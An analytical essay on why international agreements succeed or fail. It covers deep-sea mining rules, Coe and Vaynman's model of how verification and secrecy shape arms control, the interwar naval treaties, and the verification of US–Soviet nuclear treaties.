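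The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, according to Alberts and Alegría in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Seventeen are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico and cover 1.23 million square kilometres. Before anyone can mine commercially, the members have to agree on a mining code, which they have been working on since 2014. In July 2026 they put off further talks until March 2027, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports. They have yet to settle how to divide the revenue, how to put a price on damage that scientists can't yet measure, or how to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land. By the end of the July meetings, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or pause.

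Delay protects the seabed less firmly than the ban protects Antarctica. Under the 1994 revision, a state can demand that the ISA finish the code within two years. If the ISA misses the deadline, it must still consider applications to mine. The island state of Nauru made this demand in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023, but no company has yet applied to the ISA for permission to mine.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up permits under the 1980 law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold ISA exploration contracts, applied soon afterwards through an American subsidiary. In January 2026 NOAA, which handles the permits, began accepting combined applications to explore and mine. The company filed one the next day and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal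 Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of that area overlaps with its ISA contracts. NOAA says mining is a freedom of the high seas, like sailing or fishing. The head of the ISA says any country acting alone would break international law.

The ISA opened an inquiry into whether the company's subsidiaries were still keeping to their contracts. Two of them challenged the inquiry at the law of the sea tribunal, in the first contentious case before its seabed chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). In July 2026 the chamber let the inquiry continue but told the ISA to respect the subsidiaries' right to due process. That month the ISA also extended one subsidiary's exploration contract by five years, and its members failed to agree on whether to ask the chamber for an opinion on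 mining outside the convention.

No one is yet mining the seabed commercially. In May 2026 NOAA certified one of The Metals Company's exploration applications, meaning it considered the company qualified but had not yet granted a licence. Conservation groups have sued because NOAA did not release the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision on certifying its combined application by mid-December, according to Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification*. A NOAA official told an industry conference that the first mining permit would follow within 12 months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, published in a newsletter sympathetic to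 the industry.

The other states still have some leverage. The convention forbids its members to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside it. Members could close their ports to the ore or penalise companies that ship and refine it, much as the tuna commission's members stopped buying bluefin from rogue vessels. The Legal 500 warns mining companies that they could face legal trouble in other countries. But it's not clear how many governments would turn away metals that their own industries want.

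### What the High Seas Treaty adds

The High Seas Treaty took effect in January 2026. It reached 100 parties in September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The treaty lets its parties create protected areas in international waters and requires environmental impact assessments for activities that may harm those waters. It also provides for sharing the benefits from the genes of marine organisms, which researchers study for medicines and other products. The parties will decide many of the working rules at their first conference in January 2027. If they can't reach consensus on how to share those benefits, they will need a three-quarters majority, according to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*.

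The treaty can do little about the dispute over mining because it leaves seabed minerals to the ISA and the United States is not a party. It also leaves fishing to the regional organisations. But it improves on the objection procedure in the whaling and fishing treaties. A party can opt out of a protected area only on certain grounds, and it must then, as far as it can, take its own measures with an equivalent effect.

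### Early timing or a small prize?

The Antarctic Treaty survived the 1982 Falklands War between Britain and Argentina, whose claims in Antarctica overlap. The two countries did not fight there, and both stayed in the treaty and took part in the minerals talks. The treaty's regular meetings and its freeze on territorial claims probably helped, though neither side had much to gain by carrying the war farther south.

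Antarctic cooperation has worked less well for krill, small crustaceans that companies turn into fish feed and dietary supplements. A related convention of 1980 governs the fishery. In 2024 its members failed to renew a rule that spread the catch over several areas, and in 2025 the fleet reached the overall limit of 620,000 tonnes and had to stop early. China and Russia have also blocked proposals for new protected areas. Many of the same governments have kept the mining ban for decades, but they can't agree on how to limit a catch that earns money now.

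Early agreements therefore seem to have succeeded mostly because little was at stake. The bans that held best covered things few people wanted, such as Antarctic ore, Arctic fish and bombs in orbit. Early timing still made a difference, because a strict ban was easier to impose when nobody had to give up a business. If a banned activity becomes more attractive, the same treaty text requires more restraint, as the Arctic agreement would if valuable fish moved north.

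The seabed case is an imperfect test of early agreement because the country now challenging the rules never accepted them. No one has shown that mining the seabed there will be profitable, either. In November 2026 the United States auctioned mining leases in its own waters off American Samoa. According to Van Dyke's *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*, only one company bid, and it won about 127,500 square kilometres for the minimum price of $6 million. The nodules there look poorer than those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, so the price may be a weak guide to the value of mining elsewhere. But the American government also wants the metals so that it can depend less on its rivals, and a government with that aim may be willing to break with a treaty even when the expected profit is small.

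## Why do rivals so rarely limit arms, and why did they limit battleships?

A government that wants seabed metals to depend less on its rivals is concerned with its position relative to theirs. The same concern pervades arms talks, which seldom end in agreement. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. The count even includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies.

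It is odd that rivals so rarely limit arms, because arming is expensive. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of world output. As in the prisoner's dilemma, two rivals that arm would both be better off if they both held back. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a government that is keeping its word could prove it by letting the other side inspect. They ask why governments so rarely do that.

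### Deals that one side can check alone

In the model, country B may build up its arms while country A watches B. In each period, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes a costly step against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to invest in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, B reveals its new strength at once, because a stronger country can demand a larger share. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, and B can try again in the next period.

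Without a deal, B arms itself, and A either tolerates this or responds with force or more arms. Both lose money they could have kept. Under a deal, B stays unarmed, and A rewards B with better offers, funded by what both save.

A may be able to check the deal using only its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, because B does not open itself to inspection. It is possible only if

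δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here δ is again the weight a country puts on the next period. S is the surplus, the total the two sides save through the deal, and the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be after arming successfully than after being punished for a breach. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses the reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, since everyone then sees the result, or if the attempt fails and A notices. The right side is what B can expect to gain, minus the cost of the attempt.

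With δ = 0.9, k = 0.1, S = 1, λ = 0.2 and G = 4, the condition becomes 0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.62, so A must have at least a 61 percent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. The required chance rises quickly if arming becomes more valuable or more likely to succeed.

| Chance that arming succeeds in a period (λ) | Gain from success (G) | Lowest workable chance of detection (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 61% |
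| 0.20 | 5 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 85% |

The numbers are only illustrative. S and G are independent here, but in the full model both depend on what a conflict would be worth to each side.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of detection the transparency requirement. Deals on large, slow and distinctive weapons meet it most easily, so warships should be easier to limit by a closed deal than cyber weapons of similar importance. A limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much more when the other side has none. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, is harder to limit because breaches look like ordinary business.

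### Why inspections can make a deal unsafe

If A's own intelligence is too weak, the two countries can make an open deal, in which B raises the chance of detection by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or handing over records. If openness had no other effect, the two countries in the model could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A would see a breach at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Signing would therefore not weaken A militarily, and both sides would save money for as long as the deal lasted.

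But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also see how thick the walls are, where the guards stand and what else is parked there. That knowledge makes an attack on the base more likely to work. A deal therefore has a security requirement too: openness must not help A so much that A would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 10, and ignore any delay before either side can act. B could get 4 by expelling the inspectors and arming. A could get 5 by attacking, using only what its own spies have learned. A deal must give each side at least that much, which leaves 1 to share. If inspections make an attack worth 6.5 to A, the two sides need 10.5 between them, and no division of 10 can satisfy both. Even if B complied perfectly and A knew it, B would still be right to fear an attack, because B has no way to hold A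 to a promise not to misuse what its inspectors learn.

The severity of the transparency–security trade-off depends on what else inspectors would see near the thing they came to check. Factories that make fissile material, the fuel for nuclear weapons, are few and large, and they work slowly. Technicians could quickly assemble a warhead from that material at almost any military base and claim to be testing conventional explosives. A ban on making fissile material would therefore need far less intrusive inspections than a ban on assembling warheads. The trade-off is also milder in a country where private companies own the sites and newspapers have already published most of the secrets.

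In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B refuses inspections even when everybody knows it is arming, because inspectors would damage its chances in a conflict whether or not they learned anything new about the weapons. A government's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding a weapon.

### Iraq's missing weapons

American officials treated Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspections as strong evidence of cheating. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and sent a body called UNSCOM to check. Iraq hid parts of its programmes for years, and the inspectors learned much of the truth only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family quarrel. Iraq kept obstructing inspections after 1996, but American investigators later concluded that it had suspended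 the programmes by then, intending to resume them once sanctions ended.

Many of the visits Iraq obstructed were to presidential palaces and to the Special Security Organisation. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and the organisation had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam also lived in the palaces and the organisation guarded him, at a time when the United States was encouraging coups and uprisings against him. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

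So the inspections that could have cleared Iraq were also the ones most likely to get Saddam killed. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them, and the 2003 invasion would not have happened. There is good evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors, but it does not show that the war would have been avoided. American leaders had said in the late 1990s that sanctions should stay while Saddam ruled, and a 1998 law made it American policy to support his removal, so he had little to gain by complying. When inspectors returned in November 2002, Iraq let them into the palaces, yet the United States and its allies invaded four months later. By then they may have wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

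A popular remedy is a neutral inspector, who could in principle report only whether a country was complying and keep everything else secret. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, so its case is a warning that such an inspector may not keep those secrets.

### The battleship treaties

The most ambitious arms agreement of the interwar years had no inspectors. After 1918 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning large fleets of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies considered the measure of sea power. All three had trouble paying for them. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that President Harding, who wanted a strong navy, met opposition in Congress led by Senator William Borah. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the government's budget.

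Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, built or under construction, if other countries made similar cuts. Five countries signed a treaty the following February. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), lists every capital ship each country could keep and limits the total tonnage of their eventual replacements.

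| | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling for capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, no country could start building a new capital ship for ten years. After that, a country could replace a ship once it was twenty years old. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. Each country had six months after the treaty took effect to make its surplus ships unfit for battle, and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets.

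Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. Hughes knew it would accept 60 because American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams. Japan also had reasons to accept. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a limit on Japan's fleet would bring a smaller American one, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The treaty also barred new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet with no strong base west of Hawaii would have found it hard to fight near Japan.

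The parties had to tell each other when they laid down a replacement ship and how large it would be. They had no right to inspect each other's yards, and nobody thought inspection necessary, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that much of the city could see into. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another" before long, and French and American officials were just as confident. In the model's terms, the chance of detection was high, and the chance of finishing a secret battleship before anyone noticed was close to zero.

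### Why armies and air forces escaped

The same governments also discussed limits on soldiers and aircraft, at Washington and then at a long conference in Geneva that opened in 1932, but agreed on none. France trained most of its young men through conscription, and its trained civilians could rejoin the army within days. British officials noted that these civilians included skilled mechanics, who could expand the French air force in an emergency. Airliner factories could switch to building bombers. A spy who counted the aircraft on an airfield could not tell how many the country would have six months into a war.

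Inspectors might have done better, but those who enforced the peace treaty of 1919 did not stop Germany from evading it. The treaty limited Germany to an army of 100,000 and no air force, and Allied officers travelled the country to check. The British and French officials cited by Coe and Vaynman were too generous in believing that this supervision worked. The inspectors stayed until early 1927, and by then the German army was already training pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where no Allied officer could go.

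France insisted on inspections for any agreement on land or air forces. Britain refused them, and its internal papers show that it feared exposing its military weakness. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only so long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and a minister warned that inspectors would show the French that this promise was of no use. American officials similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn about the defences of the Philippines.

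This fits the trade-off, except that the British feared losing the confidence of a friend, whereas the danger in the model is that a rival will exploit what it sees when it inspects. A simpler obstacle was that Germany demanded the right to forces equal to its neighbours', while France wanted Germany to stay weaker. Even perfect inspectors would not have settled that dispute, and Germany left the Geneva conference in October 1933.

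Coe and Vaynman mention one way around the problem of dual use. The powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that any factory making them would have been a visible breach. But no power would have given up making motor vehicles just to limit tanks.

### Cruisers, false weights and Japan's exit

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It only limited each warship other than a capital ship or carrier to 10,000 tons, and the guns on new ones to 8 inches. Few cruisers at the time were that powerful. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard design, and money that might have gone into battleships went into cruisers.

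Talks on closing the gap failed in 1927, when Britain wanted many cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer but larger ones. In 1930 the two countries and Japan agreed in London to limit all three kinds of ship. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. France and Italy did not accept these limits, but all five countries agreed to start no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936 (Article 1, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps).

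Countries kept to the treaties' limits on the number of ships far better than to the limits on their weight. The treaties used a ship's "standard displacement", its weight when fully manned and armed but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. No ship put to sea in that state, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) notes, so nobody outside the navy that owned it could easily check the figure. Naval Gazing calls Japan's Mogami class probably the worst violation. Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it announced the Mogamis as light cruisers of 8,500 tons with 6-inch guns. They weighed a good deal more, and after the treaties expired Japan refitted them with 8-inch guns. Italy's cruisers were overweight too, and Britain got proof by luck in 1936, when an explosion forced the *Gorizia* into the dockyard at Gibraltar.

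The Admiralty expected spies to miss small excesses and accepted this, since a cruiser 10 or 15 percent over the limit would not change who won a war. But a navy could hide much larger differences in size. In 1937, when the limits no longer bound it, Japan began two battleships of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The builders at Nagasaki put up so much rope screening that fishermen ran short of rope for their nets. Foreign navies knew that Japan was building battleships, but American intelligence underestimated the guns until late in the war. It was therefore much safer to rely on spies to check a limit on the number of ships than a limit on their exact size.

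Japan ended the Washington treaty by withdrawing openly, and no country had secretly broken its main terms. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the London treaty. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, two years later. In December 1934 it gave two years' notice under the Washington treaty's withdrawal clause, which ended the treaty for everyone. In January 1936 its delegates walked out of new talks in London after the other countries refused it an equal fleet.

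The United States, Britain and France then signed a weaker agreement, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), which replaced the ceilings on whole fleets with limits on individual ships and an exchange of information about construction. Better monitoring would not have kept Japan in, because its aims had changed. The model explains well which weapons the powers managed to limit, but it takes each side's aims as given.

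### Did the treaties weaken those who kept them?

Critics of the naval treaties say that the democracies disarmed in good faith while Japan built everything it was allowed, cheated, and left when that suited it. Some evidence supports them. American shipyards built so little that the US navy was well below its treaty limits in the early 1930s. British makers of armour plate closed or merged for lack of orders, and Britain had to buy armour for its new carriers from Czechoslovakia in the late 1930s. Japan captured Guam within days of attacking Pearl Harbor.

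But the United States built less than the treaties allowed because Congress didn't want to pay for more ships. In 1939, more than two years after the ban on fortifications had lapsed, the House of Representatives also voted down money to improve Guam's harbour. There is a stronger case that the treaties restrained Britain, which would probably have ordered more ships during the fifteen years in which it could build almost no battleships, though the economic slump of the 1930s would have reduced those orders.

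Limiting battleships saved money, but it is hard to measure how much. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, partly because the country was winding down a wartime force. Coe and Vaynman say that the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade while they continued to arm in other ways, which seems a fair summary.

Because battleships take so long to build, the delay outlasted the treaty. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it had 10 battleships to America's 17, still almost exactly the ratio of 1922. An open race would probably have left Japan further behind, since the American economy was several times larger. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack, reportedly thought the ratio restrained the Americans more than it did Japan.

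On the other hand, carriers had by then become more important than battleships, and Japan had more of them. The treaty had contributed to this by letting each country convert two capital ships into large carriers instead of scrapping them. Two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor had begun as a battleship and a battlecruiser. Negotiators in 1922 limited the weapon they thought decisive, and they could hardly have known that this would change.

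### Other reasons for rarity

Coe and Vaynman also test their model on US–Soviet negotiations. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but this does not show that the trade-off caused 40 percent of all arming. Other explanations fit some of the same failures.

One reason is domestic politics. A US president may want a treaty but fail to win the two-thirds Senate vote needed to approve it. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines the old idea that hawks can get such treaties approved more easily than doves because nobody suspects them of weakness. Doves have to win support, often by agreeing to more weapons of some other kind. The article finds that for doves, increases in weapons a treaty doesn't cover partly offset the cuts in those it does, so the total reduction may be smaller than it looks.

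Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks object mainly because they doubt the other side will comply, and that the trade-off rules out the inspections that could satisfy them. That may be true of senators who worry about cheating, but it does not explain why a senator whose state builds the submarines would object.

Another explanation is that governments want to win arms races. In Maurer's account of the ABM Treaty, officials used arms control to hold back a rival. Coe and Vaynman answer that a country expecting to win a race should still prefer to get its lead by treaty, which is cheaper, and the 1922 ratio did give the United States a lead over Japan. But such a treaty requires both sides to agree on who would win. If two navies each expect to end a race with 60 percent of the ships, each will demand 60 percent in the talks, and no ratio will satisfy both unless racing is very expensive. Coe and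 Vaynman leave this disagreement out of their model by assuming that both countries know everything except whether B is secretly arming.

The broadest argument against arms control is that rivals want incompatible things. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the United States wants stability while Russia and China want to overturn the existing order. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official who now works at a think tank, the National Institute for Public Policy, and he wants the United States to modernise its nuclear forces. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily get a treaty with Britain, for example, but does not need one. Trachtenberg says that the Soviet Union signed agreements to hold back American technology, cheated on them, and built up its large missiles after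 the ABM Treaty, which was supposed to make them pointless. He would keep talking to Russia and China but would not negotiate limits.

Japan's exit is the kind of outcome Trachtenberg predicts, but the fourteen years before it are harder for him to explain. In 1922 Japan and the United States distrusted each other and wanted different things in China, yet both scrapped battleships because they were short of money and each could see what the other was building. Trachtenberg shows, largely by quoting them, that Russian and Chinese leaders are hostile to the American order. He would also have to show more than hostility to establish that no limit on any weapon would leave both sides better off.

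### When rivals do agree

Vaynman argues in her book that the best time for an arms agreement is when neither side is sure what future policy will be. If opposed aims and fear of cheating were the only obstacles, the best time would be when one side had clearly become friendlier. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or street unrest makes a country's future policy harder to predict, and she finds that agreements become more likely at such moments, even if nobody can tell whether the new leader is better or worse than the last.

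Some invented payoffs show how this could work. In this example, having no agreement is worth 0 to a state, while restraint without monitoring is worth 4 if its rival complies and −6 if the rival cheats. With light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports, restraint is worth 3.75 if the rival complies and −4 if it cheats. With intrusive inspection, those values become 3 and −2. All these values include the burden of monitoring.

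| Chance that the rival would comply | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.00 | −3.23 | −1.50 | No agreement |
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.13 | 0.50 | Intrusive monitoring |
| 80% | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.00 | Light monitoring |
| 90% | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.50 | Informal restraint |

A country that is 90 percent sure of its neighbour doesn't bother with a treaty, but if a coup there reduces its confidence to 80 percent, it wants one with some reporting. Vaynman calls this path hedging. A country that is 90 percent sure its enemy would cheat also signs nothing, but if a new leader there raises the odds of compliance to 50 percent, it becomes willing to risk an agreement with inspectors. She calls this path risking, and her main example is the INF Treaty of 1987. Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing over the treaty that September because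 they could not tell whether the new Soviet leaders meant to comply.

Her other cases, listed in the index to *Enemies in Agreement*, include the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration by India and Pakistan, and the 2015 Iranian nuclear deal. The theory helps explain why two countries sign an agreement after refusing for ten years, even though their weapons and secrets are the same, which the trade-off alone can't explain. It is less useful to a negotiator choosing when to start, because upheaval can also bring to power people who want no limits. Japan went through a lot of upheaval between 1930 and 1936, including the murder of another prime minister, and came out of it determined to leave the naval treaties.

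## Why did US–Soviet nuclear limits hold, and why have they lapsed?

The United States and the Soviet Union started with limits that each could check from outside the other's borders, as the naval powers had done in 1922. Both understood early on that inspectors could expose their secrets. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report warning that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Soviet diplomats raised the same worry at the UN in 1959. Later treaties went further as each side found ways to see more, or decided it had less to hide.

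| Agreement | In force | Main limit | How the parties checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | since 1963 | No nuclear explosions in the air, in space or under water | Air samples, seismometers, satellites |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–77 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Missile defences | Satellites |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 |
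| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspections, data exchange |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspections until 2020, data exchange until 2023 |

### The 1963 test ban

In the 1950s, scientists found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in milk and children's teeth, and governments came under pressure to stop testing. Wind carries debris from an open-air test across borders, and American aircraft had detected the first Soviet bomb from such debris in 1949. An underground test keeps most of its debris in the ground. It also shakes the ground, but seismologists of the time couldn't always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. American officials therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

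By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven, down from twenty. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had told his officials three would be enough, but the negotiator denied saying so. Khrushchev regarded inspection as spying, and President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept fewer than seven. The two sides also hadn't agreed on how large an area inspectors could search. In August they and Britain signed a test ban that exempted underground tests and needed no inspectors.

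Fallout declined after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, although France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did little to constrain weapons designers. Kennedy had promised his generals an active underground programme in return for their support, and the two superpowers carried out more than a thousand underground tests after signing. In 1974 they agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Senate did not approve that treaty until 1990. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, credit joint experiments of this kind with changing both sides' views of what their instruments could do.

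### Silos that a satellite could count

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers to the Soviet Union, but the talks failed. In 1972 the two countries agreed on a similar freeze. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could photograph Soviet missile fields well enough to make inspectors unnecessary. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes many months to build, so neither side could expect to add many without being seen.

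President Johnson restarted the process with a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes Johnson's warning that an arms race in missile defences would bring "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) followed, and in May 1972 they produced the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on missiles.

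The interim agreement froze land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped launchers on submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other sensors, which the treaty called "national technical means", or deliberately hide weapons from them.

Satellite images show how many silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The United States was fitting 550 of its silos with a missile that carried three warheads instead of one. When it finished in 1975, the same 1,054 silos held 2,154 warheads, and the Soviet Union was doing the same with its own missiles. Governments had again limited what they could count, and the competition moved from silos to warheads, as it had earlier moved from battleships to cruisers.

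The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, while the United States closed its site in North Dakota in 1976.

### Why the limits were worth keeping

These treaties rested on mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither side could attack without suffering terrible retaliation. Suppose each side has 1,550 warheads and a surprise attack would leave the victim with 400. If the attacker has secretly built another 100, and each destroys one more of the victim's warheads, the victim still has 300 to retaliate with. That is enough to ruin any country, so the attacker has gained very little from the hidden warheads. If each side had only 200 warheads and an attack would leave the victim with 50, the same 100 hidden warheads could destroy all 50 and leave the victim unable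 to retaliate.

A good missile defence would undermine this calculation. An attacker who could shoot down 350 of those 400 warheads might think it could survive a war, so the other side would build more missiles to make sure it couldn't. By limiting defences, the two countries made it less dangerous to limit missiles.

The superpowers were also roughly equal by 1972. Ten years earlier the United States had several times as many warheads, so a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. At the time of SALT I, the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles and the United States had more warheads and bombers, so each government could tell its generals that it was not behind. Retaliation for a breach was also simple because there were only two parties.

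As usual, domestic support for the limits came in exchange for other weapons. Perkovich quotes Stuart Symington, a senator and former air force secretary, who complained in early 1972 that the administration was using the SALT talks to "sandbag the Congress" into buying more arms.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

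The treaty created a commission where officials from the two countries could discuss doubts about compliance in private. After failing to resolve the radar issue there, the Americans accused the Soviet Union in public. Some people in Washington wanted to leave the treaty, but the Reagan administration stayed in and later said it would sign no new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar came down. In 1987 Soviet officials let members of Congress walk through the unfinished building. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

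Egel and Vaynman use the case to show that a violation need not end a treaty or prevent the next one, since the two governments signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. But this breach was easy to tolerate, because the building was enormous and years from completion, and it would have defended very little without interceptors. The commission failed to resolve the matter for six years. The Soviet Union gave way under new leaders who wanted further agreements, so the treaty's main contribution was a clear rule that made the radar hard to justify.

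### Missiles on trucks

The INF Treaty dealt with missiles that satellites could easily miss. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, which could reach all of western Europe and was carried on trucks that moved at night and hid in forests. The United States prepared to station similar weapons in Europe. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up the whole class of missiles. According to Perkovich, the Pentagon official Richard Perle promoted the idea partly because Congress pays for new weapons more readily when an administration appears to seek arms control. Six years later, to general surprise, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted.

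The United States at first demanded inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could ask to see in return, including stealth technology and radar, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

Memoirs and Politburo records suggest that Soviet political leaders stopped believing their generals about inspection and concluded that the armed forces opposed it mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these might be embarrassing but would not help the United States in a war. Earlier Soviet leaders had also worried, as Egel and Vaynman note, that openness to the West would undermine the regime's authority at home, but Gorbachev was less afraid of this.

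The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 let inspectors visit only listed sites. Inspectors checked the numbers each side had declared and watched crews blow up, burn or crush the missiles. They could also return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Once they named a site, their hosts had nine hours to get them there.

Each side could also post inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The Americans monitored a factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals, that had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. A scanner at the factory gate could show whether a canister held an SS-20 without revealing how the SS-25 worked. This eased the trade-off between transparency and security more than a promise of discretion could, because the inspectors never saw the secrets.

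By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American officials knew the Soviet Union could have hidden some. But hidden missiles would have become unreliable without test flights, and a single sighting would have proved a breach, because no missile of that kind was legal. A few dozen hidden missiles would also have changed little while both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads.

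### Counting warheads

START I, signed in July 1991, used similar inspections to reduce long-range weapons. New START, signed in 2010, set lower limits and got closer to counting the warheads themselves. Twice a year each side told the other how many missiles, bombers and warheads it had deployed and where. Each missile had its own identifying number, and each side notified the other when it moved a missile between bases.

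Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base they chose one missile, and the crew opened its front end. Covers hid the warheads' shape, so the inspectors could count them but learned little about their design. They then compared the count with the figure the base commander had given for that missile.

Such spot checks can deter cheating even though they cover few missiles. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A government that cheated enough to matter would run a high risk of being caught within a year or two.

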